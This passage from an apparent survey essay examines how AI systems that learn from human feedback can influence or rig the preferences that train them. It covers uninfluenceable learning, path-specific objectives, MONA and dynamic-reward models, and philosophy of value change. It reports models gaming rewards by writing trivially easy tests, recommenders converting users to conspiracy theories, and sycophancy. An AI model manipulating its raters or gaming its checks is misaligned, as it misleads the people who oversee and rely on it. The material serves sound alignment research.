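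A worse consequence of riggable learning is that an agent may choose an action that scores lower under every reward function it could learn. Suppose the child knows that the parents will disagree, and asking the mother now loses the child 1 point under both reward functions. If the child asks the mother, it learns the banker function and scores 9. If it asks the father, it learns the doctor function and scores 1. A child that maximises the reward function it ends up with will therefore ask the mother, even though asking the father scores higher under both the banker function (10 rather than 9) and the doctor function (1 rather than 0). Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never makes such a choice if its learning process is unriggable, whereas any riggable process will produce this behaviour under some relabelling of its reward functions. The equivalent for an assistant would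 be to spend a month behaving in ways that users dislike by their present standards, and would also dislike by the standards they are about to acquire, because the new standards are easier to meet.

### Learning what people would have said

The paper proposes a remedy that works for any learning process and explains it with an envelope. If an agent has to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence the content. If it has to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the note itself. If it has to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write a note, but that note is no evidence about what would otherwise have been there.

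To apply this generally, a designer picks a default policy π, such as doing nothing. For each environment, the designer works out which histories π would produce, feeds them to the original learning process, and averages the results:

P(R | μ) = sum over h of P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The agent's actual policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the new process is uninfluenceable. For an apology assistant, the default could be never launching, and the reward would be the one raters would have taught the assistant in a world without the product.

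Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a grid of twelve squares. The father stands one square west of the agent's start and the mother two squares east, with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Taking the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker function, taking the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor function, and each turn subtracts 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and until then its reward function is an even mixture of the two. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk east to the mother, so her answer defines the correct reward. Both agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates each action's long-run value by trial and error, with 1,000 runs for each set-up.

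| Parents' answers | What the standard agent learns to do | Its value by its own reckoning | Its value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
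| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the standard agent still walks over to ask her, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. When both parents are certain to say "doctor", the agent avoids asking, because under the even mixture it gets half of the 10 for the money. These results illustrate the definitions more than they test them, since the scoring assumes that the mother is right.

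Using the construction requires knowing what would have happened under the default policy. That is easy in the grid, where the mother gives the same answer whenever the agent asks. A company would have to estimate how people would rate apologies in a world without its product. Ratings from before the launch become outdated for reasons unrelated to the product. People who never use the assistant are also a flawed comparison group, because they receive apologies from people who do use it, so their standards change too.

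### Incentives that appear during training

The agent in these examples knows the relevant probabilities and plans accordingly. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that a training procedure can favour influence without such planning. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. They call an incentive to cause this shift hidden if the learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist. A seemingly harmless change to the training method can reveal a hidden incentive.

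In one of their tests, an agent cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating lowers its present reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The designers want an agent that maximises only its present reward, which means defecting, and simple learners did defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, because the selection step favoured learners that had raised their own later rewards by cooperating. Even without population-based training, a Q-learning agent kept cooperating in three of five runs, because its previous and present actions were correlated. A company that tries out several versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the best ratings after a month is selecting in a similar way. It could favour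 versions that change their raters, even if each version learned only to write a good next reply.

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner changes one copy to benefit later, the next learner to arrive there gets the benefit instead. The method doesn't need a model of people's preferences, but it needs several populations that don't affect one another. In tests, it reduced undesired behaviour to nearly the normal level, except in some small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It failed in a simulated news recommender, where seeing a topic always made users more interested in it.

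### Changing the objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change what the agent maximises. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their agent scores each action by the return it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under a default action:

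value of action a = return from a, with the delicate state Z set to what it would be under the default action

In their example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the robot could push that person into a river. An ordinary agent does so. The path-specific agent computes its score as if the person stayed on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short route. The agent responds to changes in the delicate state but has no incentive to cause them, which is attractive for a system that learns from people whose standards develop. Counterfactual reward learning fits the same framework, with the reward-learning process as the delicate state.

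To use the method, a designer has to draw a causal graph, decide which parts of it are delicate, observe them at least partly, and estimate how they would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues describe choosing the delicate parts as a complicated ethical decision. Experiments alone can't identify the required effects beyond a single time step, so the designer also needs a simulation or further assumptions. In the simulated news recommender, three versions of the method reduced the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. Context swapping slowed the drift at first, but it also made the recommender more accurate, and preferences drifted more in the end.

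Where these methods remove a reason to influence people, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, estimate the influence and charge for it. They train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. For comparison they want the preferences that users would have had without any recommender, and they approximate these by simulating one that shows items at random. The recommender then maximises a weighted sum of three scores for the items users choose:

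engagement by current preferences + ν₁ × engagement by initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement by no-system preferences

In simulation, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 7.49 by users' current preferences, −0.08 by their initial ones and −1.09 by their no-system ones. The penalised version scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. The improvement on the last two measures is unsurprising, since they are part of its training objective. Two other results are more informative: engagement, the first measure, fell by about 30%, and the scores were similar (5.48, 5.61 and 4.43) when training relied on a learned model of the users. All of these results come from simulated users, in a set-up that the researchers designed to reward shifting preferences.

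The method needs varied historical data, an assumed rule for how people choose given their preferences, and a believable approximation of the system's absence. A random recommender may be adequate for a news feed, but random replies from an assistant would not resemble having no assistant.

### A test with language models

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) test a related idea on language models. In one task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes test cases for a programming problem, then writes the program, and its reward depends on whether the program passes those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. It earned high measured reward, but its programs did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA instead trains each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be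 later. The overseer must make this judgment without seeing the step's later results. Over ten runs, models trained this way earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

MONA requires an overseer with reasonable foresight, but no estimate of a world without the system. It removes the incentive to make later feedback easier to satisfy, but not the incentive to please the overseer in the current step. The paper therefore excludes sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear in a single reply, from the problems MONA can solve. It also advises against training today's systems this way, because they would lose good strategies that the overseer doesn't foresee. Because MONA takes the overseer's standards as given, it offers no protection if those standards change between training runs.

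### Raters from a world without the product

Under the counterfactual construction, the assistant learns from people whose practices may no longer exist. In a world without the apology assistant, most raters still prefer the long letter, so an assistant that learns from them keeps writing long letters even though length now means nothing to the recipients. Its learning is uninfluenceable, but it is out of date, which is the problem retraining was meant to fix.

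A defender can answer that the construction should have been applied to complete histories, not just texts. In the formalism, a reward function scores complete histories, which can include how someone wrote a letter. If the counterfactual raters value real effort at 2, the learner can keep that value and combine it with present facts. Length no longer indicates effort, so the learner scores the two texts equally, which matches what recipients now say. The learner would also register a loss that the fifty-fifty split does not show, because a long letter used to be worth 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 to its recipient on average and a letter from the assistant is worth 0.

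This reply works well where people value something that the change leaves intact. But the learner must find out that raters cared about effort, which comparisons between texts don't reveal. The reply also runs into trouble with acts that the product itself has made common. People in a world without the assistant may never have needed to decide whether a friend who spends ten minutes correcting its draft has made a real effort. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this difficulty when they note that, to learn a reward by asking a parent, a designer must first define "asking" and "parent". They add that a process which people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants uninfluenceable learning has to settle such definitions rigorously in advance.

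Another reply is to update the baseline at each decision by asking how the current raters would develop if the system did nothing from then on, as some path-specific objectives do. The baseline then reflects people as they are now, but it also includes the system's past influence on them. If ordinary use makes people want 2% more warmth each month, every monthly comparison looks harmless, but after three years people want about twice as much. A designer therefore has to balance how current the baseline is against how independent it is of the system.

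### Influence without an incentive

Removing the incentive to influence people does not remove the influence. The apology assistant gained nothing by making long letters meaningless, but they became meaningless because it wrote good letters for everyone who asked. In the news recommender, even a policy that chose articles at random caused some drift, and accurate policies caused more because they showed people their favourite topics more often.

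Krueger and colleagues give a reason to accept some of this. Good arguments and evidence also change people's minds, and a system with an incentive to keep preferences fixed would resist those changes too. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt add that deliberate influence is more dangerous than accidental influence, because a system that is trying to have an influence will search for whatever works. They compare the delicate state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives careless handling. Their method is safe when the delicate state is stable in this sense, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm.

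But stability is an empirical matter, and it seems hard to prove, though one counterexample can refute it. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides, but also that the articles a person finds most interesting might happen to be the ones that radicalise them. A recommender that wasn't designed to influence anyone's politics would then radicalise people just by recommending interesting articles. The meaning of a long apology seems even less stable, since heavy ordinary use is enough to destroy it.

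The remaining option is to restrict influence itself, whatever its motive. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider a strict version in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which requires people's reward functions to develop exactly as they would if the system did nothing. In most of their examples, the only policy that meets this requirement is to do nothing. Penalizing departures from that baseline is milder, but it still penalizes a tutor who awakens an interest in mathematics in the same way as a feed that awakens an interest in conspiracy theories. To permit the tutor and restrain the feed, a designer needs a standard for judging the changes in people's interests.

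## Decide which changes in preference should count

Carroll and colleagues open their 2024 paper on changing preferences with the case of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and tells it to refuse any future request for fast food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. The assistant can follow her earlier instruction or her current one. It could also aim to satisfy the preferences she will have next year, but then its best plan might be to soothe her worries about her health so that she enjoys her burgers and is glad she changed.

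On the third view, more data about Alice won't settle which of these evaluations should count. Someone has to make a moral choice among her preferences before, during and after the change. Even a training method that seems to avoid this choice depends on one, because its objective has to score Alice's meals by some set of preferences.

### Rewards that change

The usual model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), a decision model in which the person's reward function can change and the AI's actions can change it. The extra ingredient is θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything in the person that affects how they evaluate an outcome. Actions now affect both the world s and the person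 θ, with probabilities

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

and each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). People can also evaluate what happens at times when their preferences are different. Alice can have a view this morning about what the assistant should do when she is hungry tonight.

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. If one policy is best under all of them, the designer can choose it.

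In the paper's main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he has his original preferences at the next step. His two reward functions are:

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | −100 | 10 |
| Bob's preferences as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

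The original Bob never wants to see this content, even when he has become a conspiracy theorist, while the other Bob always wants to see it. No policy is best for both, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

One natural objective is to maximise real-time reward, which scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over a long period comes close to this, since each click reflects what the user wanted at the time. If the system shows conspiracy theories for ten steps, the first step scores −100 and the other nine score 100 each, for a total of 800. Doing nothing for ten steps scores 100. Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher, by 20 to 0, but from three steps onwards the system scores higher by converting Bob.

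Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, maximising real-time reward over a long enough period always favours the change. The system loses reward once, while changing the person, and gains reward at every later step. A shorter planning period removes some of these incentives but can create others. For example, clickbait brings a click immediately, but the user loses trust later.

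The totals of 800 and 100 show that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if the two Bobs' rewards share a common scale, and philosophers dispute whether one exists. Either Bob could also change the result by exaggerating. If the original Bob reported −1,000 instead of −100, converting him would bring −100 over ten steps and the system would leave him alone. But if the converted Bob then reported 1,000 instead of 100, the total would rise to 8,000, and each could keep exaggerating further to reverse the result.

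An alternative is to learn Bob's preferences at the start and maximise reward by those alone. This protects Bob if he starts with his original preferences. But suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist when the company learns his preferences. By those preferences, showing him the content gives a reward of 100 per step and doing nothing gives −100, so the system keeps showing it, although Bob would return to his original preferences after one step without it. If he changed back by chance, the system would convert him again over his objections. This is value lock-in, in which a system holds people to earlier values they would otherwise have revised. Retraining may not help, because a locked-in Bob will express the same preference when the company asks again.

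Maximising initial reward can push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An assistant that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry. It then keeps him there, at a real-time reward of −10 per step, because he originally wanted to be a poet.

### Eight objectives

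Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these two, and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Behaviour it permits or forbids | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Permits any influence that pays off over the whole period, including converting Bob | Long periods often favour influence that people would object to |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything that happened | Permits converting Bob, even when there is only one step | Earlier objections don't count at all |
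| Initial reward | The person at the start | Forbids converting the original Bob, but permits keeping a converted Bob as he is | Locks in a bad starting point, and can make the later person very unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become if the system did nothing | Forbids converting Bob, but permits pushing Derek into poetry | Gives up on helping people improve on their natural development |
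| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with preferences that develop exactly as they would if the system did nothing | Forbids all influence on preferences | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the present step | Forbids converting the original Bob, but permits clickbait | Leaves influence that pays off immediately, and makes the system less capable |
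| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer picks as correct | Depends on the designer's choice | Requires the moral choice, and can still push people away from the chosen preferences |
| ParetoUD | Every person the user could become | Permits influence only if all of them rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Standard methods for training language models fit more than one row. Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. They also list it under myopic reward, because training usually optimizes one reply at a time. Learning a reward model once and then training a system for long conversations is closer to initial reward. For example, a therapy chatbot that learned its rewards from a client who endorsed unhealthy habits of thought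 might keep encouraging those habits, even if the client would otherwise have come to question them.

The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, chooses only among "unambiguously desirable" policies, those whose expected total reward is at least as high as that of doing nothing under every reachable reward function. It selects a policy that no other policy in this set beats under one reward function without doing worse under another.

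Suppose a language tutor can offer no lessons, a short weekly lesson or a long daily one. A beginner rates these at 0, 5 and −5 per week, and the enthusiast that the beginner might become rates them at 0, 5 and 20. They disagree about the best policy, but both prefer the weekly lesson to nothing, so ParetoUD permits it. A schedule of only daily lessons fails. However, a schedule that alternates between weekly and daily lessons averages 0 for the beginner and 12.5 for the enthusiast, so it also passes, and somebody still has to choose between it and the weekly lesson.

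In Bob's case, the original Bob rejects conversion, so ParetoUD recommends doing nothing. ParetoUD is also more restrictive for systems with more power to influence people. A system's policy must be acceptable under every reward function the system could bring about, including those it could produce only by manipulation and never does. A more persuasive system can bring about more reward functions, so its policy must be acceptable under more of them.

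### The same numbers with a different answer

Even with a better formula, the moral choice would remain, as another of the paper's examples shows. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Her ratings and the rules for how actions change her preferences are the same as Bob's.

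Many people think the trainer should nudge Diana but the recommender should not convert Bob. No objective that depends only on the mathematical structure can give both answers. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model leaves out relevant facts, such as that exercise is healthy and conspiracy theories are false, but they doubt that anyone could include every morally relevant fact for a general-purpose system. The hard part is choosing the objective, because once a designer has chosen one, the problem can always be rewritten as an ordinary MDP with a single reward function.

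Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. Designers can restrict a system to improvements that every version of the person accepts, which may leave it with little to do, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

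The argument rests on small examples, which prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. It also assumes that the designer knows all of the person's reward functions and how each action changes them. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since the designer would still face the moral choice even with full knowledge. Like the counterfactual methods, the analysis needs a baseline of doing nothing, which is hard to define for an assistant.

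Two other limits matter more for learning from feedback. In this model, a person's reward function is whatever a reward-learning method would produce if it ran on them today, so in the apology example it would change even if raters had changed only their beliefs about what length shows. Carroll and colleagues think a change in belief generally shouldn't count as a change in reward, but they doubt that learning methods can fully separate the two.

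The model also has no direct way to represent what people think about the change itself. Bob can rate conspiracy theories, but he can't say that he is happy to change his mind as long as nobody tricks him. A designer would seem to need that information to treat him differently from Diana.

### Giving each self a weight

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a rule for decisions that may change what a person values. The person should maximise a weighted average of the utilities that their past, present and future selves assign to each outcome. Pettigrew writes about people making their own choices, but a designer could apply the same rule to Bob.

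Suppose each of the three selves has a weight of one third. If Bob has his original preferences, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 with his past and present selves and 100 with the future self it would create, an average of −33. Doing nothing scores 10 with all three, so the system does nothing. Now suppose the system has already converted him. Showing him more conspiracy theories scores −100 with his past self and 100 with the other two, an average of 33. Doing nothing scores 10 with his past self, −100 with his present self and 10 with his future self, an average of −27. The system therefore keeps showing him conspiracy theories, even though the same weights would have stopped it from converting him in the first place.

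Changing the weights can change the answer. The system leaves the original Bob alone as long as his future self has less than 55% of the weight, and the trainer nudges the tired Diana only if her future self has more than 55%. To leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, a designer has to give their future selves different weights, and the reason for the difference must come from outside the calculation. The average also needs a common scale for the selves' utilities, such as the sum of real-time rewards. A designer can still use weights to express partial trust in a later self, and might plausibly trust it less if somebody manipulated the person into becoming it.

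### How the change came about

Ammann (2023) argues in *The Value Change Problem* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A change is legitimate if the way it came about gives the new values authority. Legitimacy here depends on the process, as it often does in political philosophy, where a government may be legitimate because of how it came to power even if it governs badly. Judging the process avoids having to judge the new values by either the old values or the new ones.

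Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. One suspects that jazz has something valuable to offer, and spends weeks listening and going to concerts until the music makes sense. Another joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. The third becomes obsessed after a recommender system shows them video after video about jazz. All three end up with the same taste, so any difference in legitimacy must lie in how they acquired it. Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends mainly on how far people determined the process themselves, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. By this test, the first change is legitimate, the second is not, and the third is unclear. Ammann offers the test as a starting point rather than a complete account.

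The risk of causing illegitimate change grows with a firm's ability to change the people who use its algorithms, which Ammann, following earlier work, calls performative power. The risk of preventing legitimate change is easier to overlook. Ammann connects it to "value collapse", an idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. When people express a value as an explicit measure, such as a student's grade average, they tend to pay less attention to whatever the measure leaves out, so they have fewer chances to notice that the measure is wrong.

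Suppose a firm uses AI to screen job applications by its existing criteria. A human screener might see an unusual applicant and realise that the firm should be looking for something else. The AI system is more likely to reject that applicant, so the firm loses the chance to learn. A reward model is an explicit measure, like the firm's criteria, and a system that optimises it strongly could leave people with few examples of anything else to like.

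Ammann's test works best when one person's values change. In the apology example, every sender freely chose to use the assistant and could have stopped at any time, but the recipients did not choose for long letters to lose their meaning, and none of them could have prevented it. It is unclear whose self-determination should decide whether that change was legitimate.

### Preference formation as a control problem

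Designers who accept this approach still have to turn it into requirements for a system. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat the development of preferences as a control problem, in which a system must steer a changing process while keeping it within limits. They draw on research in psychology and economics to argue that preferences have several layers (short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values), which all change over time and form partly through interaction. They expect AI systems to influence preferences whatever designers do, so they try to specify limits on that influence.

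Their model tracks the world, the person's preferences and the person's beliefs. It also separates the system's actions from the way it presents information and options, since designers control the presentation. The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole period, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** the layers of a person's preferences should not conflict with one another by more than a set amount.
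- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of the period, the person should not regret what happened by more than a set amount.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences should stay close to what they would have been under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences should not be expected to grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should preserve that person's future options.

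The constraints can make up for one another's weaknesses. A converted Bob does not regret his conversion, so reflective endorsement alone would allow it, just as final reward does. Epistemic integrity would forbid it if the conspiracy theories are false. Unlike Carroll and colleagues, Kanwal and Tran separate beliefs from preferences, so their model can in principle distinguish a rater who has learned something from one who now wants something else. But beliefs and preferences are both hidden, and the system has to infer them from behaviour and feedback.

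Bounded influence shows how much depends on the details. At each time t, Kanwal and Tran measure

gap(t) = distance between the person's average preferences under the system and under the baseline

and require that gap(t) never exceed a limit δ and that the sum of all the gaps not exceed a budget B. They describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but gap(t) is the whole difference that has built up by time t. A sudden jump in preferences is therefore allowed if it stays below δ. The sum has a different problem, because a lasting change counts again in every period. If a tutor awakens an interest in mathematics that puts a student 0.1 away from the baseline for good, monthly measurements use up a budget of 1 in ten months, however welcome the interest is.

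A better baseline helps. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a human tutor, who might have awakened the same interest. But anyone who chooses that baseline has already decided that a tutor's influence is acceptable. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for being so cautious that it would often recommend inaction. Their own constraints are more flexible only because somebody has to set the tolerances, the distance measure and the baseline. They give no values for these and report no experiments. They acknowledge that the problem is underdetermined until people decide which changes count as improvements, and they aim to make those decisions explicit so that others can examine them.

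### When the standard itself changes

All of these proposals rely on people's judgements about acceptable influence, and a widely used system could change those judgements. People whose assistants have steered them towards new hobbies for years may come to see this as ordinary help and say they chose the hobbies themselves. By their own account, they would pass Ammann's test. A company might also loosen the tolerances in Constructive Alignment each year to match what its users now find acceptable. To judge whether the standard changed legitimately, we seem to need another standard, which deployment could also change.

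A designer could fix the standard before launch so that the system can't affect it, as in uninfluenceable learning. But people sometimes have good reasons to revise their views about influence. Doctors once commonly kept cancer diagnoses from patients for the patients' own good, and many people would now call this an unacceptable way to influence patients' choices. A system built with the older standard would keep treating the practice as acceptable, which is another case of value lock-in.

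The best reply seems to be that a standard for how values change can also apply to changes in that standard. A new standard should be accepted only if it came about in a way that people would approve of under both the old standard and the new one. If doctors changed their practice after years of open argument with patients and with one another, even a doctor who disagreed with the result could accept that the process was fair. In the hobbies case, nobody argued for a new standard, and people just got used to being steered. Their earlier selves could reasonably object to that, so their present selves' approval would not be enough. This requirement is easier to satisfy than ParetoUD because the two sides only have to agree on the process.

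Slow drift could still pass this test, as it can pass one whose baseline moves with each decision. People should therefore also compare a new standard with much older ones. If they conflict, people should discuss the change rather than block it automatically.

A standard is also safer if it protects people's ability to reverse a change, because they can still correct the standard if it turns out to be mistaken. Ammann draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they have reason to keep their ability to change their minds. The empowerment constraint in Constructive Alignment has a similar purpose. Protecting this ability is not a neutral position, since someone who valued obedience or tradition above all might reject it.

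The objection shows that deployment can influence any standard of legitimacy, but that isn't a reason to prefer the other views. Retraining follows whatever standard people currently hold, and a counterfactual baseline relies on the designer's guess about the standard they would have held without the system. A designer who makes the standard explicit can at least check whether it has changed.

A change is much harder to reverse when a whole community shares it. Someone who came to love jazz through a recommender can stop listening to it, but a sender who gives up the apology assistant can't make long letters a sign of effort again while everyone else still uses the assistant.

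## Ratings get their meaning from social practice

A long letter can be a sign of effort only if other people read it as one. On the fourth view, some values depend on other people more deeply than signs do, because these values have no content apart from a social practice. A social practice is a shared, learned way of acting whose participants enforce standards of correctness.

The argument that ratings get their meaning from social practice draws on a puzzle about how examples determine a rule, and on an account of things like money, which exist only because people recognise them.

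### How examples fix a rule

Suppose a teacher writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and asks a pupil to continue. "12" is correct if the rule is to add 2, but the same numbers fit endless other rules, such as adding 2 up to 10 and 3 after that. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein drew a paradox from such cases. If any action can be interpreted as following a rule, it can also be interpreted as breaking it, so the rule doesn't determine which actions are correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes the paradox in full.

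Saul Kripke developed the paradox in a 1982 book. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you now work out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic claims that by "plus" you have always meant "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum you have done fits quus as well as plus, so perhaps 5 is the answer that agrees with your past use. Nobody believes that, but if 5 is wrong, some fact about you must make it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic grants you a perfect memory and full access to your own mind, and argues that you still won't find such a fact. If you say you learned a general instruction for adding, the sceptic reinterprets the instruction.

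Your disposition to give sums doesn't establish that you meant addition by "plus". People have no disposition to add numbers too large for them to grasp, so their dispositions don't settle what "plus" means for those numbers. Dispositions also include mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If her dispositions fixed what she meant, 28 would be the right answer to the question as she understood it, and she could never make a systematic error. A similar problem arises for a reward model, which learns what raters are disposed to choose. If it predicted their choices perfectly, it would reproduce their systematic errors, and nothing in the choices would identify them as errors.

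In the solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, the standard for what someone means comes from a community whose members compare answers and correct one another. We can say that Jones means addition if Jones's answers agree with ours often enough and the wrong ones look like slips in a procedure we share. This is useful because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the same way. Kripke presented the sceptical argument and this solution as the argument that struck him when he read Wittgenstein. He endorsed neither, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out.

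Many philosophers reject the solution. If there are no facts about what anyone means, there seem to be no facts about whether someone uses the word "means" correctly. *Community Rules* (2013) disputes the conclusion that an individual could not follow a rule alone. A community has also given only finitely many answers, so its agreement on past cases can't settle the next one any better than one person's past answers can. The philosopher George Wilson accepts something like this and holds that what we mean by a word is settled only over time. Critics reply that this makes meaning subjective.

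Even if the community solution works, it doesn't show that values depend on practice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which "125" is correct. It is the sum of 68 and 57 whatever anyone thinks, and it is also the right response given what we mean by "+". If everyone started using "+" for quus, only the second kind of correctness would change. Similarly, a change in how people use "helpful" could change what a rating means without changing what people care about. The fourth view needs an account of how a practice can create what it describes to support the conclusion that what people care about has changed too.

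### What recognition creates

John Searle gives such an account in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). Some rules regulate behaviour that could exist without them. People could drive before anybody required them to keep to one side of the road. Other rules create the behaviour they govern. Without the rules of chess, two people could push pieces of wood around a board, but neither could checkmate the other. Rules that create behaviour have the form

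X counts as Y in context C

An institutional fact holds because people collectively accept a rule, such as the rule that certain printed pieces of paper count as money in a particular country. Individuals can still be wrong about such facts. A forged note is not money even if a shopkeeper accepts it, and a genuine note that falls behind the printing press is money even though nobody knows it exists. But if everyone gave up the rule, the notes would no longer be money.

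Sally Haslanger distinguishes two kinds of social construction in "Ontology and Social Construction" (1995). Social factors construct something causally if they help to bring it about or to make it the way it is. They construct it constitutively if its definition has to refer to them. Long hours at a desk may cause a bad back, but we can define a bad back without mentioning employment. Landlords are constructed constitutively, because we can't define a landlord without mentioning property and rent. Much of Haslanger's work uses this distinction for criticism, since people can challenge an arrangement more easily once they see that it isn't natural. A practice can therefore make something what it is without being good, so someone who holds the fourth view doesn't have to approve of whatever a community does.

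### How a technology changes a practice

In "The Looping Effects of Human Kinds" (1995), Ian Hacking argues that people, unlike quarks, can change in response to how they are classified. People who receive a diagnosis may learn what others expect of them and behave differently, until the description no longer fits and experts revise it. Ratings could produce similar loops. For example, if readers start to call a polished tone "machine-like", writers who don't want to be mistaken for machines may drop it, and raters may mark it down. The next assistant would then learn to write more roughly, and readers might soon distrust roughness too. The raters at each stage may have judged correctly by the standard of the time.

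Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina apply a related idea to technology in "Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change" (2022). Following the philosopher John Dewey, they treat values as tools for evaluation that people carry over from earlier situations. When a technology creates a situation where these tools work poorly, people may adapt an old value or recognise a new one.

Other philosophers of technology study conceptual disruption, in which a technology makes an established concept hard to apply. The mechanical ventilator is a familiar example. Doctors used to declare death when breathing and heartbeat stopped for good, but ventilators kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. Doctors could not satisfactorily classify these patients using the old criteria. In 1968, a Harvard Medical School committee proposed a criterion based on the brain. On a constitutive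 reading, the committee was deciding how to extend the concept of death to a new condition.

A language model may change human practices without taking part in them, as the ventilator changed medical practice. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that the norms that make a model's outputs correct or justified belong entirely to people, because only people can hold one another to account. But people use those outputs and adjust what they expect from one another. The norms can change only through people's responses, so people could in principle resist the change.

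A model may also weaken the correction that keeps standards in place. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) points out that two speakers can both say "fairness" while applying different criteria. When an assistant gives in to a user's insistence, it adopts the user's criteria, and the user never discovers the difference. In the paper's small test of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both tended to follow users on contested questions and scored poorly on revising their positions for good reasons. The test doesn't show that anybody's use of "fairness" changed as a result.

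### The constitutive argument

The argument below combines these ideas and applies them to AI systems that learn from feedback. None of the philosophers above states it in this form.

1. People value some things as instances of a kind, such as a sincere apology or a courteous act.
2. Whether behaviour belongs to such a kind depends on standards of correctness.
3. For some of these kinds, a social practice partly sets the standards, and nothing outside the practice fully settles which behaviour belongs.
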